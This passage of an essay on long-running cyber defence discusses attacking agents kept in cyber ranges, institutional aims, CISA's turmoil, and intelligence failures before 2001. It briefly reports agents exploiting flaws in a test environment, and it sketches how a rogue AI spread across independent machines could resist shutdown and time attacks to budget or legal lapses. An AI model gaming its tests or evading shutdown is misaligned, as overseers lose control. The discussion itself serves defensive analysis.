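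Developers' safeguards, such as filtering training data and teaching models to refuse, do little against an attacker who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents of their own that can break into systems. Existing defensive tools look for vulnerabilities but are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. A scanner might list 400 flaws in the hospital's software, while an attacking agent could show that three of them together give access to the contractor's passwords.

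The proposal would keep attacking agents in audited cyber ranges, which are replicas of real systems cut off from the public internet. Each version of an agent would have to pass tests that determine where it may operate. Defenders would use the agents' successful attacks to develop patches and tests, and use records of those attacks to train separate agents that only detect and repair. These separate agents could then work on real networks.

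This fits a divided defence better than the paper's title suggests. The attacking agent pursues its goal flexibly, but only inside a replica and for a limited time, and people decide what to do with its findings. This supports Branwen's claim that some work needs agents, but it doesn't show that any of those agents need a standing goal on a live network.

An attempted break-in either works or fails, which makes it a convenient source of reward for reinforcement learning. The danger is that defenders would be rewarding systems for getting past barriers and then relying on a barrier to contain them. This is a practical worry, because the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face began by exploiting flaws in a testing environment. Zhuo and colleagues themselves doubt that alignment training alone can keep attack skills in responsible hands, and suggest strict controls on who can use them.

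Their argument also concerns a particular kind of attacker, a criminal who wants the most profit from many victims and moves on when an attack fails. Finding and fixing flaws early works well against that criminal. But a unified AI adversary targeting one power company will keep looking for whatever the replica left out, such as an old relay or a contractor's habits.

### Could the whole system acquire an aim of its own?

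A commenter on Drexler's open agency model objected that even if every part behaves well, the parts together could move towards a goal nobody chose, just as a company full of decent people can do harm. The commenter added that such goals can be hard to change. In Drexler's model, a person can redirect a planner by rewriting its prompt, but they can't change the habits of a whole organisation that way.

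Drexler conceded much of this in 2019. He wrote that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and that the conditions for avoiding the problem need further study.

In the running example, the hospital's log reader flags odd accounts, and officers at the coordination body decide which flags deserve a case. Engineers might retrain the log reader on those decisions to reduce false alarms. If the officers are busy and favour cases they can close within a week, then after several months the log reader could mostly flag intrusions that are easy to resolve. The system as a whole would then work towards closing cases quickly, although nobody chose that aim and an inspection of any one part would probably find nothing wrong.

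The coordination body could catch this by planting a few faint, realistic signs in the records each month and counting how many reach an officer. It would also have to train the log reader on what eventually proved hostile, rather than on what officers chose to pursue. Both measures require someone to oversee the whole arrangement, so dividing the work creates a new job for the institution.

### Planning that people can inspect

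Defenders of the division reply that planning can be a service like any other, as it is in the open agency model. Drexler sketched a version for engineering design in which one part of the system discusses with people what they want, and another turns the discussion into precise requirements for scoring candidate designs. A shared library keeps useful results for later work. No part has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

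Inspecting plans gives people less control than it seems to. An official who chooses one plan from three conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about what they want. Choosing from four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits, while even a two-kilobyte plan contains 16,000. The planner therefore supplies nearly all of the content, and the official can't have considered every detail.

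Officials can say much more by setting requirements and asking for revisions. The hospital's four-hour limit on downtime, for example, rules out a huge number of plans. Inspection is a reasonable answer to Soares when people can state what matters and test a plan against it. It is weaker when a plan's harm depends on something that neither the official nor the critics thought to test.

### Memory in a case file

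Long defence also needs memory. The institution can keep this in its own case file, as staff do for the weekly watch, instead of relying on an AI system that works on the case continuously. Each entry gives the observation, its source and date, and the evidence for and against any link to other entries. The file also lists searches that found nothing, so that nobody mistakes an unexplored possibility for one that staff have ruled out.

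Soares points out that many human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and he expects AI systems to make similar gains outside their training. A case file is like a small textbook about one attacker. It can make the model much more capable on each new query than it would be alone, but people can read, correct and remove the file.

The file only partly solves the problem, because staff may stop checking what the AI system adds to it. The institution can test for this by giving the file to a new officer and a model from another company. If they can explain the current aim and carry on the work, the institution probably controls the aim. If they can't understand the notes, the case depends too much on the old system.

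### Linking faint signs over six months

Suppose an attacker is preparing to damage a substation. In January, a hospital's security team sees a maintenance contractor log in from an unfamiliar device. In March, a bank notices that a company with no employees has bought a used protection relay, a device that disconnects power lines when it detects a fault. In June, an engineer finds that the settings on a relay of the same model briefly changed. The signs come from computer security, finance and electrical engineering, and each has an innocent explanation.

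Suppose also that the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 before anyone sees the signs, and that each sign is 20 times as likely if an attack is under way. One sign raises the chance to about 0.2 percent. All three raise it to about 44 percent, if their innocent explanations are independent. If the January login is missing, the other two raise it to about 4 percent.

But collecting everything produces false leads. With 1,000 unusual events in each of three fields, there are a billion ways to combine one event from each. If one combination in ten million looks connected by chance, investigators will have 100 false leads. A search therefore needs some reason to connect events, such as the contractor's link to the substation or the model of relay.

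A standing AI agent would watch all three fields throughout, with its own notes and permission to follow any lead. The alternative is a series of bounded queries against the shared case file. They would miss different things:

| Difficulty | Standing agent | Repeated bounded queries |
|---|---|---|
| The January login looks trivial | May drop it from its notes, leaving no trace | Lose it unless staff store weak signs |
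| Nobody suspects a link between the bank and the grid | Can search for one unprompted | Miss it until somebody asks |
| An early theory is wrong | May build on the error for months | Can start afresh, unless the file repeats the error |
| The attacker plants false records | May spread the error through all its later work | May repeat the error, but staff can trace and remove the entry |
| The engineer's doubts are in no record | Misses them unless somebody passes them on | Also miss them, but the officer can phone and ask |

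The agent's main advantage is that it chooses the next question itself. Suppose tracing the strange relay settings back to the January login takes six more questions. If an officer reviews the answers and approves another question once a week, the search takes six weeks, while an agent might finish in an afternoon.

The officer can recover most of that time by approving a search instead of a single question. For two hours, the system may run any query on the power company's records and the case file. To look at the bank's records, it has to stop and explain why, and the officer decides whether to ask the bank. Going from the power company to the bank and then to the hospital would take two such decisions. Even if each took two days, the four-day delay would be small in a campaign that had already lasted six months, but it could be disastrous if the attacker was about to open the circuit breakers.

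This arrangement still needs somebody to suspect the relay in June. To find links that nobody suspects, the coordination body can order a monthly search that compares weak signs from all three fields. It would have to keep those signs, many of them about innocent people, for at least a year, and the hospital and the bank would need a lawful way to share them. The AI system can suggest where to look next, but if the officer approves every suggestion without considering it, the system is directing the inquiry, regardless of who owns the file.

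On this task, bounded queries can perform almost as well as a standing agent if the system has some freedom within each search, the institution keeps a record of signs that look worthless at the time, and an officer will still order the June search after five monthly searches have found nothing.

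## Can an institution hold a goal and keep it for years?

An officer who orders a sixth monthly search after five have found nothing may simply be stubborn. If she leaves after the fifth, the sixth will happen only if the coordination body shares her aim. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can have an aim at all, and the dispute affects how defenders make and record decisions.

### Are institutions agents?

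Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, even though an organisation is nothing more than people arranged in a certain structure. They borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. A court or a company can pass this test if somebody can act on its behalf, its positions are consistent with one another, and it reliably forms true beliefs from the available evidence.

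The opposing view is that only individuals have goals, while institutions have rules and incentives. On this view, "the agency wants the attacker out" is shorthand for facts about its staff, for example that the director will lose her job if the power fails. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) defends a version of this view.

Both sides agree about what organisations consist of but disagree about whether anyone could explain an organisation's behaviour from its members' views alone. List and Pettit's best evidence that no one could comes from a puzzle about voting.

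### Three officials and one decision

Suppose three officials at the coordination body must decide whether to cut off a suspected attacker. They all accept that they should act only if the threat is real and the action is lawful.

| | Is the threat real? | Is the action lawful? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
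| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for acting and then rejects the action. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. He argues that any group that professes a purpose will face it and has to impose consistency on itself as a whole.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining votes can meet four conditions at once when the questions depend on one another, as these do. The procedure must work for any consistent views the members might hold, give consistent answers to all the questions, and weigh all members equally. It must also settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question. An institution therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions.

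The institution could require more than a simple majority, but then it might not reach an answer. With *k* connected questions, a majority larger than (*k* − 1)/*k* always gives consistent results. For three questions, that means more than two-thirds, so all three officials would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on the threat, the law or the action, so they would reach no view on any of them, and the attacker would stay inside.

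The contradiction would also disappear if the officials' views lined up along a single spectrum, perhaps from hawkish to cautious, but B and C have different reasons for holding back. Discussion might bring them closer, but List and Pettit see no good reason to rely on it. Giving one official the final word would be quick and consistent, but would waste what the other two know.

List and Pettit prefer to drop the last condition, so that the answer to one question can depend on the votes on others. In a premise-based procedure, the officials vote on the threat and the law, and the decision follows from those votes. The body acts, although two of its three officials think it shouldn't. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether to act. The body doesn't act, but it has no agreed reason on record. Next year's officials can't tell whether their predecessors doubted the threat or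 the law, so they won't know whether new evidence would have changed the answer.

The choice also affects how often the body makes mistakes. Suppose each official answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the threat is real and the action is lawful, the body acts about 80 percent of the time under the premise-based procedure and about 70 percent under the conclusion-based one. If the action is lawful but the threat is a false alarm, the body wrongly acts about 9 percent of the time under the first procedure and 7 percent under the second. When missing an attack is much worse than disrupting an innocent company, officials should probably vote on the premises.

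That procedure can still lead the body to take an action that all its officials oppose. This happens if there is a third condition, that the action will work, and each of three officials doubts a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the body acts. Moen describes a case of Pettit's with this structure.

List and Pettit argue that the dilemma supports the idea that groups can be agents. Two bodies whose members hold identical views can reach different decisions because their procedures differ, so the members' views alone don't explain what the bodies do.

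Moen replies that officials know the procedure and will vote with it in mind. Official B thinks the action is unlawful and wants to prevent it, but an honest vote under the premise-based procedure leads to action. If B dishonestly votes that the threat isn't real, B and C form a majority on that question and the body doesn't act. B's preference then decides the outcome, and the procedure meant to give the group a mind of its own has made no difference. Moen argues that no voting procedure can guarantee honest votes, and doubts that List and Pettit's remedies would work in practice.

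B's tactical vote also puts a falsehood in the case file. Two of the three officials believed the threat was real, but the file records that the body found no threat, and the officer who opens it in July may accept that finding. Asking each official to write down their own reasons would make the tactic riskier for B and easier for a later reader to spot.

The proposal requires institutions to choose actions for their results and change actions that fail, but it doesn't require them to have minds. An institution can do this to the extent that its rules make whoever holds a given post look for failures and respond to them. Moen's argument is still a useful warning, because people carry out those rules. If most of the staff privately want something else, the institution may stop pursuing its official aim long before anyone changes its mission statement.

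### How aims decay

Staff can also lose sight of an aim while following the rules faithfully. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals. An organisation makes rules to serve its purpose and rewards staff for obeying them, until obeying the rules becomes the purpose. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US labour department ruled that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time with Americans at an American base. A response team would make the same mistake if it refused to look at the hospital's warning until somebody filled in the right form.

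Another problem is that the people who set an aim (principals, in economics) rely on other people (agents) to pursue it. The agents usually know more about the work and have interests of their own. The hospital's director can count the intrusions the team dealt with this quarter, but can't easily see how hard it looked for others it may have missed.

Public agencies often have several principals who want different things. In September 2026, CISA was trying to hire hundreds of people while its latest budget plan called for further cuts (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Defence is particularly exposed to budget politics because a successful year can look like one in which nothing happened. Cutting a team saves money at once, but the damage may not appear until after the next election.

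Mission creep, the gradual addition of new aims, can be harmful too. CISA's main work is protecting computers and infrastructure. Under President Biden, it also tried to influence how social media companies moderated posts, including those about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Critics saw this as a threat to free speech, and the Biden administration denied that it was. Whoever was right, the dispute has continued after the work ended and has spread to largely unrelated matters, including the information-sharing law.

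An organisation can also outlast its goal. The American charity March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines had made polio rare. The change was reasonable, but it shows that an organisation's survival is only weak evidence that it has kept its goal.

### Response teams since the Morris worm

At least one institution in computer defence seems to have held a goal and kept it for years. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It overloaded thousands of computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of the internet at the time. Researchers worked out fixes within days but had trouble distributing them, partly because many sites had disconnected to protect themselves. Later that month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up what became the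 CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, so that people would know whom to call in the next emergency.

Governments, universities and companies then created their own teams. Another worm in 1989 exposed poor communication between the teams, and in 1990 a group of them founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It now has hundreds of members around the world.

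The CERT centre is still at Carnegie Mellon 38 years after the Morris worm. It now does more research and puts more effort into getting software flaws fixed, while national and company teams handle most incidents. This looks like adaptation rather than a change of goal, since the centre still aims to limit the harm from attacks on computers.

The centre probably lasted partly because it had a stable host and few powers to fight over, and because its funders kept seeing new attacks that showed why it was needed. The network of teams around it also helps, since no single government can close them all. But the centre mostly gives advice and passes on warnings, which is easier to sustain than pursuing one determined adversary for years. Its survival may also make such institutions look more durable than they are, because teams that closed are easier to forget.

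### American cyber defence since January 2025

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents and learn from failure. It was loosely modelled on the US board that investigates transport accidents. Greene (2025), who led the team that drafted the order and later sat on the board, describes its work in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* The board completed three reviews. The last found that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which China stole tens of thousands of US government emails. Microsoft's chief executive responded by telling all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

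The board's fourth review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. In January 2025, before the board could finish, the new Trump administration dismissed its members and those of every other advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, which was created in the reforms after 2001. In its memo, the department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

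By September 2025 the administration had kept the order that created the board but had appointed no replacements, so the board still existed on paper with nobody left to pursue its aim. A year later, members of Congress were proposing new boards. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported on a bill from Senator Ed Markey in September. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a second bill in November. If either passes, the new board will start without a finished account of Salt Typhoon.

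Greene wants the old board back, so he is not a neutral judge of its value, but he admits a mistake in its design. Many people saw the board as part of CISA. During the response to Salt Typhoon, the aim of learning from the attack started to interfere with stopping it. Companies worried that CISA would pass on what they told it, and were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies.

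CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025 (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Some of its programmes depended heavily on individuals. David Stern, the main person behind its ransomware warnings, was among the leaders who left later. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress complained that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge.

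If each analyst has a one-in-three chance of leaving and only one understands a long case, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody who remains can explain it. If three analysts understand it and their departures are independent, that chance falls to 1 in 27. In practice, cuts often remove whole teams together, so a good case file matters more than this calculation suggests.

CISA has begun to rebuild. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances in September 2026. In June the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs and said CISA had about half the staff it needed. Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that the nominee for director gave only general answers at a Senate hearing on 19 November about how he would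 restore the agency's abilities. CISA therefore enters December 2026 still hiring and weaker than it was two years earlier.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the agency's initials, is a test of whether a widely shared aim can survive political disagreement. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of an attack with one another or with the government. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and Congress renewed it in early February, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

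Further short extensions have kept the law in force until 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced a stopgap spending bill on 8 December that would extend the law again.

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes sharing information about attacks. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Trump administration wants a straightforward renewal and that 35 business groups asked for ten more years. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support a long extension without new limits on government pressure over online speech, a demand that stems from his anger at CISA's earlier work with social media companies. As with the three officials, the outcome depends on procedure as well as on how many people agree.

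The lapses seem to have done less damage than this history might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Because his members already share with one another, he is well placed to see whether existing sharing continues but less likely to come across companies that never started. He was more definite in blaming lower staffing and funding for fewer alerts from CISA.

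CNAS explains that Congress gave the law an expiry date to prompt a fresh debate. The proposal leaves goals to people partly so that people can abandon them, and an expiry date is a simple way to make sure they reconsider. But it also means a good goal can lapse without the legislature deciding to drop it.

### How an AI system would persist

An AI system doesn't resign or wait for a security clearance. If one machine fails, another can continue the work within minutes, because copies of the system can share skills and notes.

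In most current agents the weights stay fixed while the agent works, so copying them does not preserve what it has learned about a particular hospital. That information is only in the agent's notes, and a copy without them has as little information about the case as a new recruit. The notes may also grow too long for the model to read at once, so it has to summarise or search them and may lose details. A newer model that takes over may interpret the same notes differently, much as new officials can reinterpret an old mandate.

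People can also disrupt an AI system by switching off its machines, revoking its passwords, no longer paying for its computing or tampering with its notes. Spare copies help only if they don't all fail together. If three copies each have an independent one-in-three chance of being stopped, the chance that all three stop is 1 in 27, the same as the chance that all three analysts leave. But if the copies run on one company's account, cancelling a single contract can stop all three. A rogue system spread across many independent machines would not have that weakness.

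Over a few months, an AI attacker would probably remember more than a typical response team and recover faster from setbacks. Its advantage over decades is much less certain, because no AI agent has yet had the chance to pursue a goal for as long as the CERT centre has. Defenders are probably most vulnerable over a span of several years, when an institution may go through an election, a hiring freeze and several budget disputes. A patient attacker could time its return to a lapse in legal authority or funding, because legislatures publish the dates on which their laws and budgets expire.

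## Why did US agencies fail to put their information together before 11 September 2001?

US intelligence agencies were persistent in tracking al-Qaeda before it attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. By early 1996 the CIA had a unit devoted to the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, and the unit was still at work five years later. An essay in Responsible Statecraft (2021) counts this as a strategic success, because in early 2001 the agencies named terrorism, and bin Laden's group in particular, as the greatest threat to the country in their annual assessment. But the agencies failed to combine what they knew. Different offices had held parts of the story for up to 20 months by the time 19 al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people.

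Several official inquiries later traced who had known what. The intelligence committees of Congress held a Joint Inquiry in 2002. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers the summer of 2001. Two inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, went through the files message by message. Their reports are the Justice Department's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) and the CIA's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005).

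### Two men with American visas

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, learned that men called Nawaf, Khalid and Salem were about to travel to Kuala Lumpur. The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a valid US visa.

The FBI needed to know this because it was responsible for finding terrorists inside the United States. On 5 January 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message about the visa, but he couldn't send it without a supervisor's approval. That afternoon, a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to hold off and attributed the instruction to the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later, the same desk officer told CIA stations abroad that the travel documents had gone to the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that they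 had. Eight days after writing the draft, the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go", and investigators found no reply.

It is still unclear why the message was not sent. The CIA's inspector general said it was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. The Justice Department's investigators could not find out why, and everyone they interviewed about it said they had forgotten it.

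The CIA lost track of Mihdhar in Bangkok a few days later. In early March its officers there reported that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Mihdhar had been on the same plane, but nobody noticed until August 2001. Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. None of them got either name onto the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted an embassy or a border post.

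If 50 readers each had an independent 5 percent chance of acting, there was about a 92 percent chance that at least one would act. Nobody did, which suggests that their decisions weren't independent. Each reader could see that many colleagues had the same cable, and could assume that one of them was dealing with it.

The two men lived openly in San Diego, and in May 2000 they moved in with an FBI informant, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers in San Diego Weren't Hiding* describes. Mihdhar left the country in June. In January 2001, an informant who worked for both agencies identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship USS Cole in October 2000. Mihdhar had therefore met a leading suspect in a major FBI case. An FBI agent attended many of the meetings with this informant, but he didn't speak the informant's language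 and his CIA colleague usually didn't translate. The CIA did not formally report the identification to the FBI until 30 August 2001.

On 11 June 2001, FBI and CIA staff who together held most of the relevant information met in New York. An FBI analyst showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to agents on the Cole case, who asked why anyone had been following the men in them. She had read NSA reports that would have helped, but she didn't mention them because they carried a restriction on sharing with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

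The search for him began because one official kept worrying about the Kuala Lumpur meeting as threat reports mounted. He was the deputy chief named in the January 2000 note, and had since moved to FBI headquarters. He asked an FBI analyst at the CIA to reread the cables in her free time. She began on 24 July, found the report of Hazmi's flight on 21 August and immediately understood why it mattered. Both men were on the watchlist three days later, but they were already in the country.

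FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar and marked the request "routine", the lowest level of urgency. The office gave it to a single agent who had never run an intelligence investigation. He was busy with an urgent case until 4 September. He then checked hotels, police records and a commercial database of names and addresses, and found nothing. After the attacks, the FBI found records on Hazmi in the same database. On 10 September the agent drafted a request asking the Los Angeles office for help, and it went out the next day.

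### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, noticed that an unusual number of people under investigation in Arizona were studying aviation. In a memo dated 10 July 2001, he suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, build contacts with them, consult the other intelligence agencies and seek access to the students' visa records. He was thinking of explosives or sabotage rather than suicide pilots. He had no specific threat to report, so he too marked his memo routine.

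The memo needed to reach somebody who could test its theory against other cases. Williams's office took until 27 July to enter it into the FBI's computer system. A clerk then assigned it to an analyst at headquarters, who thought it belonged to the FBI's own Bin Laden unit. An analyst in that unit agreed to take it, wrote a to-do list on a sticky note and returned to more urgent work. On 7 August the first analyst closed the request because her unit chief wanted requests closed promptly. Nobody had done the research by 11 September, and no supervisor at headquarters had seen the memo.

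An agent in New York did read it in August. He thought the theory was wrong but didn't tell Williams, because nobody had assigned him to respond.

The FBI already had other relevant reports. In 1998 its chief pilot in Oklahoma City had noticed large numbers of Middle Eastern men taking flying lessons, and another agency had told the FBI about an alleged plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into the World Trade Center. These were weak signs, since American flight schools were cheap and good and had long attracted foreign students. Weighing such signs together is the job of strategic analysts, but the FBI had not replaced the only one assigned to bin Laden after she moved to another unit in early July.

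### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

On 15 August 2001 the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who was training on a Boeing 747 simulator. He knew little about flying and said he didn't want to be a commercial pilot. The agent in charge suspected he planned to hijack a plane. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, which stopped the lessons but did not give the agents the right to search his laptop.

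The FBI agents investigating Moussaoui doubted that they had enough evidence for an ordinary criminal warrant. The alternative was a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required them to show that he was working for a foreign power, a term that can include a terrorist group. French officials linked him to Ibn al-Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya, but lawyers at FBI headquarters decided that this evidence was too weak.

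Two other sources could have supplied better evidence about Moussaoui. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was cooperating with American investigators, recognised him from training camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. British officials received an American request for information on 21 August and treated it as one terrorism inquiry among many. The Americans asked again on 11 September. Two days later, Britain obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp, and passed it on the same day. The 9/11 Commission concluded that either fact would have settled the argument over the warrant.

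George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet had spent the summer warning the president about bin Laden, but he saw no connection to al-Qaeda, regarded Moussaoui as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had told the FBI's acting director about the arrest. Tenet's case suggests that sharing more information would not have been enough, because he knew about both the general threat and the suspicious flight student and did not connect them.

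### What stopped the information?

The most famous obstacle is "the wall", a set of rules that separated the FBI's intelligence work from its criminal investigations. The rules existed because judges and Justice Department officials didn't want prosecutors to use FISA warrants, which depend on a link to a foreign power, to get around the requirements for a criminal search.

FBI staff read the rules too broadly. In late August the headquarters analyst told a Cole investigator that he couldn't take part in the search for Mihdhar, and asked him to delete his copy of the request. He replied that "someday someone will die". The Commission found that he could have searched under the existing Cole case using all the available information. On 29 August the analyst wrote to him that the NSA's material was not cleared, although the NSA had already approved its release. The wall kept experienced investigators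 out of the search, but it doesn't explain why the CIA didn't tell the FBI's intelligence staff about the visa in January 2000, which it could have done without breaching the wall.

Secrecy went well beyond these rules. At a White House meeting on 5 July, CIA officers briefed border, aviation and police agencies on the threat, and people who attended remember being told not to pass the information on. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to field offices but never received one. Still, the CIA's Bin Laden unit did share some of what it knew. Between July 1999 and 10 September 2001 it sent more than 1,000 formal messages, about nine a week, and most went to the FBI.

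The FBI's poor computers made Williams's Phoenix memo easy to miss. The case system notified only the person assigned to a request, so everyone else named on a memo had to search for it. Sending a memo to every field office required approval from several managers, including the director, and normally took weeks. Better software could have alerted six people at headquarters to the Phoenix memo, but it would not have given them time to work on it.

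Agencies also had far too much intelligence to read. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden, and most of the threats reported that summer seemed to be aimed at targets overseas. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he had 500 analysts on the bin Laden threat instead of two. The Joint Inquiry also found that agencies had intercepted contacts between a "Khaled" and a suspected terrorist facility, but did not report some of them because they seemed unrelated to terrorism. The agencies discovered only after the attacks that he was Mihdhar, calling from inside the United States.

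No one was in charge of a whole case, and this did the most damage because it left all these smaller obstacles in place. CIA desk officers covered regions and topics, and when the agency lost the trail in Bangkok, the officer responsible moved on. By the time the report of Hazmi's flight arrived, following it up was no longer that officer's job. A CIA branch that hunted fugitives was responsible for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, so no unit had to work out what new reports about him meant.

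The agencies had tried to improve information sharing by lending each other staff. Five FBI employees worked on bin Laden at the CIA during 2000 and 2001. All could read its internal cables, but none had clearly defined duties. One followed terrorist money, another monitored cases for the New York office, and a third became in effect a CIA desk officer. Some CIA staff expected them to spot anything the FBI needed, but the FBI staff emphatically denied that this was their job. The arrangement may have made things worse, since it allowed each agency to believe that the other was making sure information was passed on.

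There was a similar gap at the top. In December 1998 Tenet wrote that "we are at war" with bin Laden and told his deputy to lead work on a joint plan. The CIA's inspector general found that nobody produced one. US agencies responsible for foreign intelligence watched for attacks abroad, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack inside the country.

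### Bad organisation or hindsight?

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argues that these were symptoms of organisations that couldn't change. In *Spying Blind*, she counts 23 times the CIA and FBI missed a chance to disrupt the plot. She traces the missed chances to the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War, which she attributes to resistance inside the agencies, the interests of politicians and career officials, and a federal government that divides power among many bodies. On this view, the analyst with the sticky note behaved as the FBI had taught her to, because it rewarded work on live cases more than following up a theory about flight schools.

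The main reply is that the clues look obvious only because we know what happened. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, which point to the attack that is coming, from noise, which is everything else that competes for attention. American officials had plenty of signals before Japan attacked in 1941, but they also had signs pointing to other places and dates. Historians could pick out the signals because they knew where and when the attack had come.

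Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous and each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, for instance, they will raise more false alarms and leaders will stop listening. After 2001 he wrote that even the best intelligence systems would have big failures. The judge Richard Posner used similar reasoning to criticise the 9/11 Commission in 2004. He thought the Commission's own narrative showed how hard the plot had been to foresee, and that the Commission had concluded too quickly that a reorganisation would help.

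Zegart (2007) tracked what became of 340 proposals for reform from a dozen unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and 2001. People had identified the weaknesses before the attacks, when there was still time to fix them, so the diagnosis didn't depend on hindsight.

This is a good answer about the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the reforms would have stopped the plot. The several hundred recommendations included some that were irrelevant, and a busy director in 1998 could not have known which ones would matter.

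The missed steps also differ in how much hindsight it takes to see them as mistakes. The CIA needed no insight into al-Qaeda's plans to put Mihdhar on the watchlist in January 2000, because its own rules called for it and it had sent its offices a reminder the month before. The Phoenix memo takes the most hindsight, since a sensible analyst could have read it carefully and set it aside. The Moussaoui case falls in between. A supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. Although he was guessing, he had thought of this kind of attack before it happened.

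Seventeen CIA officers whom the inspector general had criticised disputed the blame in a joint response to the CIA's report (2005). Tenet wrote that there was "not one shred of evidence" that the officials he worked with had failed to grasp the urgency of the threat, according to Courthouse News. He may well have been right, but Zegart's explanation doesn't require anyone to have been complacent, because worried, hard-working people can still fail to pass on a message.

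### The 2004 reforms and the Detroit bomber

Within weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators. A special appeals court confirmed in 2002 that the two could work closely together. The larger reorganisation came in December 2004, when a new law created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies, a job previously done by the head of the CIA. The law also gave a permanent legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies work together on terrorism reports and maintain a central database of suspects.

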